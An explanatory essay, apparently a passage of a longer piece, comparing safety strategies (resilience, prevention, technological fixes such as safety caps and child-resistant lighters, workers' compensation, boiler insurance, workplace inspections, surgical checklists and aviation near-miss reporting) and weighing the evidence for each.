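Engineers can design a safeguard such as an air bag only for accidents that someone has imagined. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Resilience is the ability to cope with dangers after they appear, including unexpected ones, and to learn from them.

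Resilience is broader than mitigation. A sprinkler mitigates one foreseen event, a fire in a particular building. Hospitals, savings, spare electricity supplies and scientific knowledge are useful in many emergencies, and a society can build them up without knowing which emergency will come. *Draft for comment*, an essay on safety written for the website The Roots of Progress, gives the example of antiviral drugs that work against many viruses and so would offer some protection even against one that does not yet exist.

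Wildavsky's argument depends on how well people can predict. Suppose a city can list 50 possible disasters and expects one of them in the next decade, but doesn't know which. Each would do £60 million of damage and would cost £2 million to prevent, so the city would have to spend £100 million on preventing all 50 to avoid £60 million of damage. The city could instead spend £20 million on improving its emergency services, which would halve the damage from whichever disaster occurs, saving £30 million. The improved services would also give some protection against disasters not on the list.

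The answer changes if the city learns that the disaster has a 50% chance of being a flood. A £2 million flood barrier then saves £30 million on average, as much as the emergency services would, for a tenth of the price. Wildavsky accepted this and recommended anticipation where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it, and resilience otherwise. Chlorinating drinking water, for example, is anticipation of a danger that people understand well.

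Wildavsky also argued that excessive caution prevents learning. People discover many hazards, and many ways of controlling them, by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He criticised what he called "trial without error", the demand that people show in advance that something new is safe. No one can fully meet that demand, and trying to meet it makes new things more expensive. People then keep using older technology, which has hazards of its own. A reader commenting on *Draft for comment* quotes his warning that "this very lack of change may itself be dangerous". For example, a regulator who delays a safer drug may never hear about the patients the old one harmed.

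In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas added that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another. People may have no experience of the new danger, and may lose their ability to cope with the old one. A town that has not flooded for fifty years may have nobody left who knows how to respond to a flood.

The history of CFCs supports both Wildavsky and his critics. Nobody foresaw that these refrigerants would damage the ozone layer. General research capacity later allowed chemists to discover the damage and industry to develop replacements. But this took about half a century, and CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades after their release. Learning from mistakes works best when the damage shows up quickly, stays small and can be repaired. *Draft for comment* largely agrees with Wildavsky but makes an exception for catastrophes so large that nobody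 could recover from the first mistake.

Resilience is also hard to verify as a policy. A safety inspector can check whether a flood barrier exists and is high enough, but it is much harder to check whether a city is ready for something nobody has thought of. A government can therefore easily claim to be investing in resilience while doing very little about known dangers. Wildavsky's case supports keeping some money and skill in reserve more strongly than it supports leaving out a specific precaution that is cheap and known to work.

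### Perrow on accidents that nobody can rule out

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave another reason to expect prevention to fail. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people design and run them, because these technologies combine two features.

In what Perrow calls a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and little time to intervene. Perrow's examples show why both properties matter. A university is complex, but people there rarely have to correct a confused decision within minutes. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

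Perrow's main case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania. The pumps that normally fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left valves closed on their pipes. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened, as it should have, and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The valve appeared closed from the control room because its indicator light showed only that it had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

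Each of these failures was small and would have been manageable alone. Perrow called such an accident "normal" because it followed from the nature of the system, though he did not mean that it would happen often. In his view, another safety device might not help, because it also adds parts that can interact.

If some accidents are unavoidable, it seems to follow that people should concentrate on limiting the damage. Three Mile Island gives this some support, since the thick containment building around the reactor kept in most of the radioactive material. But Perrow, who made the best-known argument that accidents are inevitable, favored prevention for the most dangerous systems. He asked how much harm the worst accident could do and whether society had a reasonable alternative. On these grounds he wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which amounts to elimination, the strictest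 form of prevention. He would have restricted some shipping and genetic research, and kept chemical plants and air travel while improving them.

His theory is also hard to test. It gives no figure for how often accidents should happen, so a long period without an accident does not refute it. Complexity is also a matter of judgement, and after any accident an analyst can usually find an interaction that nobody had foreseen.

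Bhopal, which happened in the year Perrow's book appeared, shows another limit, since ordinary neglect can cause a disaster even in a system that people understand well. The chemical plant was complex, but its managers did not need to understand any hidden interaction to know that the refrigeration was off and the flare was out of service.

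## The case for engineering around human behaviour

Better training or stricter supervision might have kept the safeguards at Bhopal working. But people forget things, get tired and put off repairs, and this behaviour is hard to change. To prevent failures like these, some engineers and injury researchers would rather change the equipment so that people stay safe anyway.

### Weinberg's technological fix

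Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made the best-known argument for this approach in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). He observed that a social problem exists because many people behave in ways that society finds unacceptable. Solving it through law, education or moral appeals, which he called social engineering, means persuading all of them to act differently, whereas a technical project requires decisions from far fewer people. He therefore asked how many social problems engineers could turn into technical ones. In a passage reprinted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he later recalled coining the phrase "technological fix" for inventions that address social problems.

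One of his examples came from Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, who had pointed out that safer cars would reduce traffic deaths sooner, and probably more surely, than a campaign to make people drive carefully. Another was the intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive that a doctor inserts once. A woman who uses one has to make only one decision, rather than stay motivated every day as she would on the pill.

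Weinberg also proposed that dry regions such as Southern California use nuclear reactors to remove salt from seawater, so that nobody would have to use less water. He had little doubt that huge plants of this kind would appear on many coasts within ten to twenty years. Few were built, which counts against his claim that it is relatively easy to judge whether a technology is feasible. His boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he believed had discouraged large wars by making them suicidal, without making anyone more tolerant.

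Weinberg conceded to his critics that technological fixes are "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they may work for a while and then fail, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. He also agreed that technology would never replace social engineering, but he thought it could give reformers more options and more time.

The historian Sean Johnston, writing in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, found that Weinberg was cautious when he wrote for social scientists and optimistic when he spoke to engineering graduates. Weinberg also had a stake in the argument, since he ended it by urging the government to put laboratories like his own to work on social problems.

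### Why advocates prefer passive protection

Injury researchers make a similar argument for passive protection, such as air bags. Its main advantage is that nobody has to keep making the right decision. A parent who takes medicine twice a day and puts it out of a child's reach 99 times in 100 will still leave it within reach about seven times a year. A campaign that halved these lapses would leave three or four, while a bottle that the child could not open would protect the child every time.

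Passive protection can also help people whom advice does not reach. Neither a two-year-old nor a sleeping smoker can follow a warning label. Bonander, Jakobsson and Nilson note in *Are fire safe cigarettes actually fire safe?* (2017) that researchers often describe the people at risk from cigarette fires as a marginalised group that information campaigns are unlikely to reach.

Safer products differ in how much their users still have to do. A safety cap works only if an adult closes the bottle after each use. A child-resistant lighter works unless someone disables the mechanism. A cigarette designed to go out by itself requires nothing from the smoker. Researchers have studied the effects of all three.

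### Safety caps and the lulling effect

By the 1950s, children were swallowing flavoured low-dose aspirin more often than any other drug, according to Bunk's *'Candy Aspirin,' Safety Caps, and the History of Children's Drugs*. Jay Arena, a paediatrician at Duke University, pressed drug companies to adopt a cap that children could not open. Duke University Libraries date the first advertisements for aspirin with a safety cap to 1958. Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970, and regulators required child-resistant packaging for aspirin in 1972 and for most oral prescription drugs in 1974.

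In 1996 Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), estimated that the child-resistant packaging rule for prescription drugs had saved about 460 children under five by 1992. His study appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (Los Angeles Times, *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver*, 1996). Packaging World's *CR packaging matters* gives this as 45% fewer deaths than he would have expected without the rule. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* puts the number saved at about 700 for aspirin and prescription drugs together. The agency's staff allowed for changes in the use of these medicines and for the general fall in accidental deaths among children, so they did not credit the packaging with the whole decline.

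The economist W. Kip Viscusi reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985). He found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with safety caps, and more poisonings from related products without them. He attributed this partly to a "lulling effect", in which parents became less careful because they thought the caps would protect their children. A parent who stops locking up the aspirin may stop locking up other medicines too. The lulling effect is a form of risk compensation, taking more risk because one feels better protected. Some parents also left the caps off because they were hard to open.

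Parents would have to become much less careful to cancel the whole benefit of a good safety cap. Suppose any child can open an ordinary bottle, but a safety cap stops 85 children in 100. If adults closed every bottle, poisonings would fall by 85%. If they left a fifth of the bottles open, poisonings would still fall by 68%. They would return to their original level only if children also got hold of bottles about three times as often as before. With an ordinary lid, any loss of caution means more poisonings.

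The findings of Rodgers and Viscusi can both be correct, partly because Viscusi studied poisonings, with aspirin as his main case, while Rodgers studied deaths from prescription drugs. A cap that slows a child down might prevent a fatal dose but still let the child swallow a few tablets. Some aspirin had also been sold with safety caps since 1958, so comparing the years before and after 1972 would miss any effect those caps had already had.

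A 1986 survey suggests how child-resistant caps could save lives and still leave many children poisoned. *Accidental ingestions of oral prescription drugs* (Jacobson, Rock and colleagues, 1989) covers 1,866 cases that families had reported to nine American poison control centres. The toxic drugs in particular tended to be away from their usual storage place, and in ordinary packaging, some other container or no container. Many of these poisonings therefore probably happened where no child-resistant cap was protecting the child.

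Some of the caps were missing for reasons other than lulling. Of the toxic drugs that children swallowed at home, 35% belonged to someone outside the immediate family, most often a grandparent. CPSC's *Child Resistant Containers Save Childrens Lives* says that some pharmacists did not know the law required the packaging, and the CDC also mentions closures that no longer worked properly.

The evidence therefore supports the caps but leaves the size of the lulling effect uncertain. The survey covered only children who had swallowed something, so it cannot show whether caps made parents in general more careless. Rodgers warned that child-resistant caps are not child-proof and that storing medicine safely matters most.

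### Child-resistant lighters

In the late 1980s, American children under five playing with cigarette lighters started about 5,900 house fires a year, which killed about 170 people. Since July 1994 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission has required disposable lighters to resist young children. In one design, the user has to press down a stiff metal shield before the spark wheel will turn. Manufacturers test each design by giving children aged 42 to 51 months a lighter without fuel that makes a sound or shows a light when it works. At least 85% of the children must fail to operate it.

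Smith, Greene and Singh (2002), in *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard*, tested whether the rule had reduced fires. House fires were becoming less common for many reasons, so they compared children under five with older children, whom the standard was not meant to stop. They had data on the following fires:

| Age of the child who started the fire | 1985–87 | 1997–99 |
|---|---|---|
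| Under 5 | 80 | 144 |
| 5 and over | 33 | 154 |

The later totals are higher because the researchers collected more reports, so only the ratio between the age groups matters. Before the standard, younger children started 2.4 fires for every one started by an older child (80 ÷ 33). Afterwards, they started 0.94 (144 ÷ 154). The second ratio is 39% of the first, or 42% after adjusting for changes in the number of children in each age group. Smith and her colleagues concluded that the standard had cut fires started by younger children by 58%. They estimated that it prevented 3,300 fires and 100 deaths in 1998.

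This is strong evidence, though the researchers worked for the agency that wrote the standard. The lulling effect could also have biased the comparison. If parents began leaving lighters around because they seemed safe, older children could have started more fires, and the younger children's share would have fallen even if the mechanism did nothing. But the estimated number of fires started by younger children also fell, from 5,900 a year to 2,400 in 1998, which would be hard to explain if the mechanism had not worked.

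People could still defeat the design. Investigators collected 59 child-resistant lighters that young children had used to start fires, and found the mechanism disabled on 13. Children also used long barbecue lighters, which the 1994 standard did not cover. The CPSC extended the requirement to those lighters in 2000.

### Cigarettes that go out by themselves

A dropped cigarette can smoulder in bedding for hours before a fire starts. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by adding two or three bands of less porous paper, which are meant to make the cigarette go out when nobody is puffing on it. In the standard test, a laboratory places 40 lit cigarettes on filter paper, one at a time. The design passes if no more than 25% burn all the way down.

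New York passed the first state law requiring fire-safe cigarettes in 2000, and every state had one in force by 2011. In *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths*, Yau and Marshall (2014) compared death rates from home fires before and after each state's law took effect. After adjusting for differences among states and in their populations, they found that the rate was 19% lower under the laws.

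That figure is probably too high an estimate of the cigarettes' effect. Smoking materials accounted for about 23% of home-fire deaths in 2010, so a 19% fall would mean the laws had prevented roughly four-fifths of the deaths they could affect. People were also smoking less, and more homes had smoke alarms. Yau and Marshall acknowledged that such changes might explain part of the fall and that their study had not proved cause and effect.

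Bonander and colleagues dealt with these trends more directly. States adopted the laws in different years, so the researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one, from 1999 to 2014. They found no statistically significant effect on total fire deaths, home-fire deaths or the number of fires started by cigarettes. Deaths from cigarette fires fell in some of their calculations, but the effect disappeared when they allowed each state to have its own trend. Their data lacked a cause for 54% of fatal fires, so they could not rule out a modest benefit.

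Some local evidence is more encouraging. *Effectiveness of the Cigarette Ignition Propensity Standard in Preventing Unintentional Residential Fires* (Alpert, Christiani and colleagues, 2014) examined the Massachusetts law. Bonander and colleagues report that the study linked the law to a 28% lower risk of home fires started by cigarettes but found no significant effect on deaths.

Laboratory tests may explain the disappointing national results. In CPSC tests on mattresses, the new cigarettes seemed about as likely to start a fire as ordinary ones. A cigarette that goes out on filter paper may keep burning on a mattress. Of the three products, the new cigarette depends least on people's behaviour, yet it has the weakest evidence of success. Passive protection doesn't require cooperation, but the device still has to work under the conditions in which people use it.

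### When a technical fix is likely to work

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules for recognising problems that technology can solve. They published them in *Nature* in 2008, and Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

1. The technology must contain most of what connects the cause of the problem to its solution.
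2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists.

Vaccination satisfies all three conditions. A vaccine acts on nearly everything that determines whether a person catches the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. People can see whether vaccinated children fall ill. Researchers have been improving the same basic technique for more than two centuries.

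Teaching children to read fails all three. No device or method contains most of what makes a child learn, and results depend on how teachers apply each method. Educators have not settled on one approach that researchers could keep refining. Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective, even over a century. They thought governments should not promise quick results from research on such problems, though they did not oppose the research itself.

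In *The Vaccine Exception*, an Issues in Science and Technology article written during the Covid-19 pandemic, Sarewitz later cautioned that vaccines are "an exception, not an exemplar". He contrasted them with masks, whose effectiveness depends on their material, how people wear them and how close people stand to one another.

The rules also help to explain the results for household products. A child-resistant lighter provides most of the protection itself, because the mechanism works every time unless someone removes it. A safety cap provides less, because an adult has to close the bottle. The new cigarettes do not clearly satisfy the second rule, because passing the filter-paper test does not establish that they prevent fires. But the rules are easier to apply in hindsight, and a legislator in 2000 could reasonably have believed that the cigarettes satisfied them.

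### Causes and costs that a fix can leave out

Critics object that technical fixes leave the causes of a problem in place and hide choices about who bears the burdens. In *The Future for Fixing*, a chapter of his history of technical fixes, Johnston (2020) observes that promoters typically name the people a fix will help and neglect those it may harm. They also present the fix as purely technical, although institutions and users often have to adapt before it works. One of his examples is "smart cities", which use sensors and software to manage urban life. Planners could apply the same label to a system designed to help drivers and to one designed to help officials find and contain protesters.

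The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess made a related criticism, which Johnston describes in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. Naess argued that enthusiasm for technical fixes favours existing ways of life, because people define the problem so narrowly that solving it doesn't require changing them.

Weinberg's own examples included an idea he labelled "really fanciful": giving free air conditioners and electricity to every Black family in Watts, a Los Angeles neighbourhood where riots had broken out in 1965, on the theory that hot weather encouraged rioting. Even if this had prevented riots, it would have done nothing about poverty or discrimination. His IUD example also involves a choice about who bears the burden, since only women face the device's medical risks. Safety caps impose a smaller burden of this kind, because adults with weak hands may struggle to open them. The American law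 therefore requires packaging that is both child-resistant and, in the words of CPSC's *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005), "adult-friendly".

Defenders of technical fixes can reply that some causes do not need fixing. A child-resistant bottle, for example, prevents poisoning without making two-year-olds less curious. Where the cause does matter, a fix can prevent injuries while slower reforms continue, which is what Weinberg meant by buying time. Social measures can also have hidden drawbacks. A campaign that tells parents to lock up their medicine makes them responsible for prevention, and children may be harmed if their parents ignore it. These replies are convincing for caps and lighters but much weaker for air conditioners in Watts, where the injustice was the main problem and a quieter summer might have made it easier to ignore.

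### The laws behind the devices

Safer caps, lighters and cigarettes all became standard because a law or regulation required them. Aspirin with a safety cap was on sale more than a decade before Congress acted. Safer cigarettes took even longer. Yau and Marshall trace the first efforts to pass a law to the 1920s. A study that Congress ordered in 1984 concluded that a cigarette less likely to start fires was technically feasible, but federal bills failed in the 1990s, and campaigners had to persuade the states one by one.

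Devices can spread without a legal requirement, as automatic braking did in cars, but the results may be uneven. One example is the flow restrictor, a plastic insert that limits how much liquid medicine a child can get out of a bottle. Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids Isn't Widely Used* reports that tests found one design clearly better than another, yet many store brands did not use the better one. Examples with good data may make law seem more important than it is, because a law gives researchers a date for comparing outcomes before and after.

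These histories weaken Weinberg's claim that technical fixes are quick, and show how much such fixes depend on the "positive social action" that he mentioned only briefly. Someone had to persuade legislators, write a test and make manufacturers comply. Public acceptance mattered too. Regulators learned this when many drivers hated the seat-belt interlock, which kept a car from starting until people buckled up. Still, the laws greatly reduced the number of people who had to change. For cigarettes, campaigners had to convince 50 state legislatures and a few manufacturers, instead of convincing millions of smokers never to fall asleep with one burning.

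## The case for law, incentives, training and organisation

Safety caps and child-resistant lighters reached most homes only after legislators and regulators acted. Jason Crawford generalises the point in his Roots of Progress essay "Towards a philosophy of safety". He grants that pressure valves and smoke alarms help, but he regards safety as a human problem that needs human solutions, such as law, training, standards, insurance and ways of reporting mistakes. Someone has to want a device, pay for it and keep it working. He notes that factory workers did not want goggles, hard hats or machine guards that slowed them down.

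Crawford mostly asserts this without testing it. Economists and doctors have measured the effects of rule changes by governments, insurers and hospitals, and the changes did not always make people safer.

### Making employers pay for accidents

In the early 1900s, an American worker who lost a hand in a machine had to show that the employer had been negligent to be compensated. The employer could still avoid paying by arguing that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured worker had been careless too. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that the family of someone killed at work received about half a year's earnings on average, counting the many families who got nothing.

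Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced this system with workers' compensation, under which the employer pays for injuries that arise from the job, whoever was at fault. Under New Jersey's law, a widow with two children was entitled to $6.67 a week for nearly six years if her husband had earned the national average of $14.83 a week. The payments were worth about two and a half years of his pay.

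Compensation is a form of mitigation, but it can also lead to prevention. Suppose a guard on a press costs $500 a year and prevents one injury every ten years. If an injury costs the employer $1,000, the guard saves only $100 a year and isn't worth buying. If an injury costs $8,000, the guard saves $800 a year and pays for itself. Most employers insure against these costs, but the incentive remains if insurers charge firms with worse records more, as they did to some extent from the early years.

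Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, looked for this effect in American data from the 1980s. Viscusi had argued that safety caps make parents less careful, so he was alert to the possibility that compensation would do the same to workers. He and Moore concluded that the employers' incentive was stronger than any such effect. They estimated that without workers' compensation, the rate of deaths at work would be over 20% higher.

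In a later summary on Econlib, an economics website, Viscusi estimates that deaths would rise by 27% if a state abolished workers' compensation and nothing replaced it. In practice, injured workers would go back to suing and might demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. Employers would still have some reason to prevent accidents, so deaths would probably rise by less.

Price Fishback had found the opposite in coal mines. In 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930, a workers' compensation law was associated with a 28% higher death rate, after allowing for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines and strikes. Using a slightly different sample, Buffum put the increase at 19%. Yet in a study of 26 states, Chelius found that workers' compensation reduced deaths from machinery. When Buffum reanalysed Chelius's data, the reduction was smaller in some versions of the analysis, and he could not rule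 out that the laws had no effect.

Fishback and Kantor think the results differ because of who could prevent the accidents cheaply. Mine owners paid many miners by the ton, so a miner could earn more by finishing loading a car before he propped up the roof, and sometimes the roof fell on him. Under the old law he would probably have received little or nothing, since the owner could blame his carelessness, but under the new law he could count on compensation. A foreman might need a whole day to visit sixty miners in remote parts of the pit, so owners found it cheaper to pay claims than to hire enough foremen. Some owners responded with first-aid teams and more safety training, but deaths still rose. In a factory, a foreman could speak to sixty workers in about two hours, and the company could put guards over the blades and gears.

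Compensation made lesser injuries easier to bear, which could lead miners to take more risks even if the prospect of a widow's pension did not. The same roof fall could bruise a miner, break his leg or kill him, so deaths could rise too. This explanation is inferred from death rates, and Fishback and Kantor cannot completely rule out better reporting of deaths as a cause of the rise. They also argue that miners were no worse off, because they had chosen higher earnings over safety, but that would be true only of miners who judged the danger correctly.

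Employers can also save on premiums without making anyone safer. Insurers charge less for safer occupations, so a firm saves money by describing a roofer as a clerk. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) looked for signs of this in investigations of accidents during tasks outside workers' official duties. When states made workers' compensation more expensive, workers earned more for bearing the risks of such tasks. The researchers interpret this as evidence of widespread misclassification.

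### Boiler insurance and the boiler code

An insurer can inspect a dangerous firm's equipment as well as charge it a higher premium. Such inspections developed around the steam boilers that powered nineteenth-century factories, which sometimes exploded.

In Manchester, an association of steam users inspected boilers but at first paid nothing if one exploded. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper, credits a British company founded in 1859 with being the first to add insurance to the inspections. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began doing the same in 1866. According to Munich Re, the insurance group that now owns Hartford, the company's founders reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer, while insurance would give owners a motive to have inspections and would guarantee their quality. If an inspector passed a cracked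 boiler and it exploded, his own company could have to pay a large claim.

In January 1871, the inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, including 47 fractures. They considered 163 of the defects dangerous. They looked inside only 363 of the boilers, so they may well have missed other defects. These figures come from a Scientific American report, reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023).

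The number of explosions they prevented is harder to establish. When Hartford opened, American boilers were exploding about 90 times a year. In 1880 there were 170 explosions, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to the company's records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881. Industry was growing and Hartford did not inspect every boiler in the country, so the increase doesn't show that inspection failed. A proper test would compare the explosion rates of inspected and uninspected boilers, which these totals do not separate.

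Even diligent inspection can also miss some defects. In 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a Hartford manager who saw no carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". His company sold inspections, so he had an interest in saying this. But if he was right, better inspection of that boiler would not have helped, and manufacturers had to change how they built boilers.

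According to a timeline from the National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors, Hartford had already drawn up construction standards in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them a year later. After the Grover disaster, Massachusetts made boiler rules compulsory, although manufacturers complained of needless government interference. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes pressure limits, including 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers, and requirements for rivets and safety plugs.

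ASME then wrote a model code for the whole country and published it in 1915. Some manufacturers opposed the limits on steam pressure, and several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements. The code committee included an insurance engineer, so experience from private inspection could inform the design of new boilers.

### Government inspectors

Most workplaces have no insurer examining their machines, so governments send inspectors. Economists have argued for decades about whether this works, partly because the effect is hard to measure. Inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, which makes the workplaces they visit look unusually dangerous. Injuries also tend to fall after a very bad year whether or not an inspector visits, which can make inspections look more effective than they are. And inspectors tell firms to keep better records, so recorded injuries can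 rise even when fewer people are getting hurt.

California's workplace regulator made it possible to get around these problems by randomly choosing some firms in dangerous industries for inspection from 1996 to 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were not randomly inspected. To avoid the problem with records, they counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the firms' injury logs.

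| Outcome | Change at inspected firms, relative to the others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | Down 9.4% | 2.1% to 17.7% |
| Cost of injuries | Down 26% | 8.3% to 51.3% |

The researchers found no evidence that inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported signs that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years.

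He also estimated what an inspection was worth. The firms' compensation claims averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26% reduction saved about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. His larger estimate, $98,000 to $197,000, assumes that every dollar of claims brings another two to five dollars of costs, such as lost production and training replacements. That assumption rests on a survey of executives' impressions, so the $33,000 figure is more reliable. It leaves out the workers' pain and any lost wages that workers' compensation did not cover.

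A US Department of Labor review that carries the study's title explains that the regulator chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list from which it drew them, so they matched them with comparison firms by industry, region and size. A few of the comparison firms might have been on the regulator's list for a visit that never took place. The study was therefore only partly randomised, although people often describe it as a randomised experiment, as *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), a plan for a later trial, does. The department rated the evidence "moderate". Injuries had been following similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused at least part of the difference.

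Even effective inspections may be too rare to reduce injuries much. Kniesner and Leeth calculated in *Abolishing OSHA* (1995) that a typical American worker could expect to see a federal safety inspector once in 75 years. If each visit reduces injuries by 9.4% for five years, about 7% of workers benefit at any one time, and injuries nationally fall by around 0.6%. Fear of a visit may also make other firms more careful, an effect the Californian study could not measure. Kniesner and Leeth cite an estimate that this deterrent effect reduces injuries by 1.5 to 3.6%.

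They also describe a factory where inspections did very little. In 1981 OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, found mercury fumes at five times the normal level at the Pymm Thermometer Company in New York. It fined the company $1,400 and gave it six months to fix the problem. Five years and three more inspections later, Pymm still had not installed the ventilation it needed. Inspectors learned only from a former employee about a windowless basement room where workers recovered mercury from broken thermometers. By 1987 more than half of the 100 workers, and some of their children, showed signs of mercury poisoning.

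Kniesner and Leeth concluded that Congress should close OSHA and rely on workers' compensation, lawsuits and wages. Viscusi, who shares their doubts about OSHA, explains that higher wages for dangerous work can give employers a reason to make it safer. By his figures, workers with a 1 in 25,000 chance of dying on the job each year earn about $280 a year extra. For every 25,000 such workers, one dies each year on average, and employers pay an extra $7 million in wages that they could save by removing the danger. Viscusi estimated these wage premiums at $245 billion a year across the country, while OSHA's fines came to $149 million in 2002.

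The wage argument depends on workers knowing what they are exposed to. People can see that logging is dangerous, but mercury may do lasting damage before anyone recognises the symptoms, and asbestos disease can take decades to appear. Pymm is therefore weak support for abolishing OSHA. It shows that small fines and infrequent visits can fail, but wages and workers' compensation had not made the factory safe either.

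### Checklists in the operating theatre

Fines and premiums give managers a reason to want safety, but staff still need to know what to do. Organisations commonly tell them through written procedures, such as the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The surgical team stops before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Members confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation, whether the patient has had antibiotics, and whether all the sponges and needles are accounted for.

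Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues tested the checklist in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009). They followed 3,733 operations at eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%. Health authorities in many countries then told hospitals to adopt it.

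*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by David Urbach and colleagues, compared outcomes before and after 101 hospitals adopted the checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations.

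One explanation is that staff in Ontario's hospitals mostly filled in the checklist without properly doing the checks. The eight hospitals in the first study had volunteered, and local teams had introduced the checklist to the staff and trained them. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used it, but a nurse can tick every box without the team stopping to do the checks. Even with help, adoption was difficult in the first study. Observers recorded whether teams carried out six basic safety steps, and the share of operations with all six rose from about a third to only 57%.

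But Urbach and colleagues worked from hospital records and did not watch the operations, so they could not tell whether staff did the checks or only ticked the boxes. Even before the checklist, Ontario's patients were less than half as likely to die as those in the first study, which left less room for improvement. The first study compared the same hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, with no control hospitals, and staff may have been more careful because researchers were watching. The true effect in a well-run hospital is probably smaller than a halving of deaths. The Ontario result still shows that deaths may not fall even when hospitals report using the checklist widely.

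### Confidential reporting in aviation

A checklist covers only the mistakes its writers know about. The people most likely to know about other mistakes are those who have just made them, and they have good reasons not to report them.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

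In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others can report errors and near misses to it in confidence. The space agency NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA's staff remove the names and send out warnings about hazards. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

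The system gives up some punishment in return for information. This is worthwhile if most errors are honest and other crews are likely to repeat them. Nobody has tested the system the way the Californian researchers tested inspections, and flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better aircraft. The number of reports does not measure safety either, because it depends on how willing people are to write them.

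### Whether compliance is too weak to rely on

The coal mines and the Ontario hospitals seem to support ranking rules and training low in the hierarchy of controls. In both, safety depended on many people taking care repeatedly, often when nobody was checking and when being careful meant losing time or money.

Other rules require much less daily compliance. A boiler code applies mainly when a manufacturer builds the boiler, and an inspector can check the result years later. Workers' compensation made some factory owners fit guards, which then protected workers even when they were careless. In these cases a social measure put a technical one in place, so objections to relying on workers' daily compliance are much weaker. The penalty also has to be large enough to motivate employers, and a $1,400 fine gave Pymm little reason to install ventilation.

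Technical measures can depend on compliance too. In 1991 a fire at a poultry plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 people. The owner had locked six of the nine outer doors to keep flies out and stop employees from stealing chickens. Keeping the doors unlocked would have taken almost no effort. Kniesner and Leeth doubted that a stronger OSHA would have stopped the owner. They suggested letting workers sue for pain and suffering when an employer shows reckless disregard for their safety. Most workers' compensation laws prevented such suits.

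## The case that no single kind of measure is enough

People can escape a building only if it has enough exits and those exits are kept unlocked. The exits at the Hamlet poultry plant were locked, so they were no use to the people inside. Jason Crawford generalizes from cases like this in The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet*. He credits many measures working together for the fact that fire rarely destroys large parts of cities anymore. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), adds that good measures can still fail if nobody has designed them to work as a whole.

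### How cities stopped burning down

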